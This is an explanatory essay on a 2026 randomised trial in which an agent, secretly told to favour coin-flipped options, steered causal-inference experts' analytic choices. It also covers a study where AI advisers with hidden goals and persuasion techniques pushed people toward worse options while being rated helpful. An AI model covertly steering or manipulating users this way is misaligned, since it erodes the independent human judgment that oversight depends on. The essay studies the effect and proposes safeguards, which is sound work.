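Briefings, checkpoints, corrections and audits all depend on a person who forms their own view of the work. That person may instead defer to the agent, adopting its choice on a question they were supposed to judge. Suppose the readmissions agent proposes to count patients who came back, so that someone who returned four times counts once, and gives a sensible reason. The medical director agrees. The choice is defensible, but she may not have noticed that the agent could have counted every return instead.

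*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that Anthropic ran to find out how often this happens. Fifty practitioners of causal inference (the methods for working out whether one thing causes another) analysed data with an agent and made a recommendation.

### A coin flip for each decision

The client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40 percent of them had signed up. The board had to decide whether to extend the service to everyone or end it, and wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and settle several other questions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options for all five decisions.

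| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences: compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their productivity levels, adjusting for other differences |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count in proportion to their production |
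| Recommendation | Roll out the service | Discontinue it |

Each of the first four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. Suppose nine small farms each gain 5 percent, and one large farm, which produces as much as the other nine together, gains nothing. The average gain is 4.5 percent if every farm counts equally, but 2.5 percent if farms are weighted by production. Only the first figure meets the board's standard.

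All the participants knew Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference. About 65 percent had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article on the trial. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news article, adds that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less and that the participants were new to the subject. They worked on the task for about an hour, using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8.

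For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that these instructions existed. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

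### How often the experts followed

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. If the agent had not influenced them, the figure would have been about 50 percent, because the coin flip did not depend on the data or the participant.

The 新智元 headline figure, that AI controls 86 percent of the experts' key decisions, is too high because some participants would have chosen the same option anyway. Suppose the agent settles a share s of the decisions, and participants agree with it by coincidence on half of the rest. Then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, which gives s = 0.72, still nearly three decisions in four. This matches the finding by Herdagdelen and colleagues that participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

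On 77 percent of the decisions, the agent revealed its preference before the participant had taken a position. On 39 percent, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When participants had already taken a position, they switched 60 percent of the time if the agent disagreed, compared with about 7 percent if it agreed. The 60 percent figure probably comes from about two dozen cases, because participants took a position first on at most about 46 of the 200 decisions, and the agent would have disagreed with them on roughly half of those.

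The agent's preference had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, which was not statistically significant (17 points, p = 0.069). It may also have led some participants to recommend a policy that didn't match their own estimate, such as extending the service after finding almost no gain, but that effect wasn't significant either (23 points, p = 0.110). With only 50 participants, the trial could easily have missed real effects of this size.

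The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly, through the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips for the analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation. An expert who keeps the final decision but leaves the earlier ones to the agent may therefore have little left to decide.

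When participants explained their choices afterwards, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Leaving the agent out needn't be dishonest, because someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will naturally give the reason without saying who or what suggested it. An auditor therefore can't detect deference by reading the expert's justification. Turner similarly concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

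### Limits of the trial

Both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent was not an error. The experts who used it seem to have done better work in other respects. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, says that serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6 percent of the analyses done with the agent and 55 percent of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

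The agent also had instructions to take a side, which ordinary agents don't have. But agents favor some options even without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many teams use the same agent and accept its suggestions, their analyses will agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as fairly low-stakes and value-neutral, and suggests that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them. This is plausible, since no real farm would lose its adviser, and a medical director who has to defend her figures to a board has more reason to argue. She also knows her hospital, whereas the participants had never worked with this cooperative. We can't tell from the trial how much either difference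 would help.

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, so it is less certain that nobody adjusted the plan to suit the data. It's hard to see how such an adjustment could have produced a 72-point effect. It might more easily have made the two nonsignificant results significant, but the paper reports both as nonsignificant.

### Persuasion and going along

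An expert might weigh the case for each option, find the agent's case stronger and change her mind, as she would with a knowledgeable colleague. Or she might accept the agent's suggestion only because it sounds competent and she has another task to get to.

We can't tell from the trial whether participants were convinced by the agent or just went along with it. A participant who repeated the agent's argument may have found it convincing or may just have needed something to write in the box. Switching sides is equally ambiguous. On 39 percent of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. That looks more like going along, but they may have weighed the argument silently.

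Still, the coin flip rules out the explanation that most participants weighed both sides fully and found one stronger. If they had, they would have reached the same answer with either agent, because the data and the possible arguments were the same whichever way the coin fell. They may have been persuaded, but largely by hearing one side of the case.

A participant who thought the options equally good could reasonably have let the agent choose. That would be harmless if the choice barely affected the result, but in the Greenfields analysis the choices could move the estimate across the board's threshold.

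A different trial could separate the two kinds of influence by varying how strong the agent's argument is. The agent would give half the experts a strong reason for an option and the other half a weak one. If the experts are responding to the reasons, the first group should choose the option much more often than the second, but if they are deferring to the agent, both groups should choose it about equally often.

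### Older research on experts and advice

A first suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, an effect called anchoring that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) collects several studies in which experts were as vulnerable to anchoring as anyone. German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number influenced their decision. Estate agents' valuations of a house shifted towards the asking price researchers had put on the listing, as much as students' did. The students admitted that the price had affected them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and credited their professional judgment.

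Automated advice adds a second problem, automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. In an older study of computer-aided detection, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a program that marked suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. The result is mainly of historical interest, because six people are very few and the program was far simpler than current AI, but it shows that an aid can make skilled people worse at the difficult cases that most need their skill.

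Requarth distinguishes between noticing that a suggestion is wrong and noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. Expertise helps with the first but may not help with the second. This would explain a result in the Anthropic trial, where neither experience, education nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. There was no wrong suggestion for the experts to catch. (A sample of 50 is also too small to detect any but large differences between groups.)

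### When the advice is wrong

Two recent studies included worse or invalid answers, so following the AI could be a mistake. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September. The 233 participants rated four options in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a friend, before and after talking to an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best.

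One study compared three AI advisers. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one had the same goal plus a set of persuasion techniques. The two misleading advisers multiplied the odds that participants preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. (If 10 percent of people would have preferred it anyway, five times the odds makes that 36 percent.) The shift reached 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 for emotional ones. Between 76 and 87 percent of participants called the misleading advisers helpful, so user satisfaction is a poor test of advice. The participants weren't experts working in their own field, and the best choice is more debatable for an emotional decision, such as how to handle a fight, than for a financial one, such as which fitness tracker to buy.

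*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) tested work closer to expert analysis. Twenty professionals with varying skill in data science thought aloud while doing a hiring test from a major US company, all with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output. Expertise therefore seems to give some protection against invalid work, as it did for the coding users who knew more about their task. However, the sample is tiny, and people who delegate more may differ in other ways.

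An organisation could test whether its staff defer to agents by planting errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score. They labelled the score as coming from a person or an AI, and varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The hospital could do the same with old analyses. If its analysts correct a wrong adjustment less often when the label names an agent, the label is affecting their judgment.

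### Keeping an independent judgment

Warning people probably isn't enough. In a study that Requarth describes, participants wrote essays on contentious issues while a program offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the views the suggestions favoured, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference. People overseeing an agent also need relevant knowledge and a way to see its work, which a general warning doesn't give them.

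KIberblick suggests noting which option you favour before prompting the agent, and Anthropic's researchers propose that an agent could ask for the expert's view before giving its own. The trial didn't test this, but it gives some indirect evidence. If participants who had taken a side switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and about 7 percent when it agreed, they ended up with the agent's option in roughly 77 percent of cases, (60 + 93)/2. That is only somewhat better than 86 percent. A written choice with reasons may hold up better than a remark in a chat, and it also lets the director see when she has changed her mind. If she changes four of ten recorded choices after talking to the agent, she can ask herself what new reason she had for each.

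Another proposal is to have the agent give the best argument for every option. An agent can do this, since the one in the trial argued for whichever side it was assigned by coin flip. The trial didn't test whether hearing both cases reduces deference. The expert could use a fresh session for each side, so that the agent isn't defending a choice it has already made. She should ask for the best honest case rather than a harsh attack.

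Turner recommends standing instructions that make the agent state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. He also wants to know how the alternatives would change the conclusion, which an agent can calculate. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the Greenfields analysis. If 15 of them put the gain above 4 percent, it hardly matters who made the choices. If only 8 do, the recommendation depends on questions such as what the cooperative means by productivity, which the board should answer itself.

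A second expert who hasn't seen the agent's view offers a more independent check, but only if they don't consult the same agent. If two experts each choose the agent's preferred option 86 percent of the time, and otherwise decide independently, they will agree on 76 percent of two-way choices (0.86² + 0.14²), compared with 50 percent if they chose at random. Someone who saw only their answers could mistake the agent's influence for confirmation. The second expert can make the judgment calls from the question and a description of the data and leave the code to the agent, since redoing the whole analysis by hand takes longer and may introduce more errors.

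For the readmissions analysis, the director could combine these ideas in the briefing.

> Before you choose a method, list every choice a competent analyst could reasonably make differently. Don't indicate which option you prefer. Wait until I have recorded my choices and reasons. Then give the best honest case for each option I rejected. Run the analysis with every workable combination and show me which choices change the conclusion.

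The agent still decides what goes on the list. The researchers in the Greenfields trial knew where the four decisions were because they had designed the task, but nobody has marked such decisions in the hospital's data. If the agent treats "readmitted patients" as the only measure, it won't list readmissions per discharge as an alternative. The director should ask the second expert to write a list too, before either of them sees the agent's.
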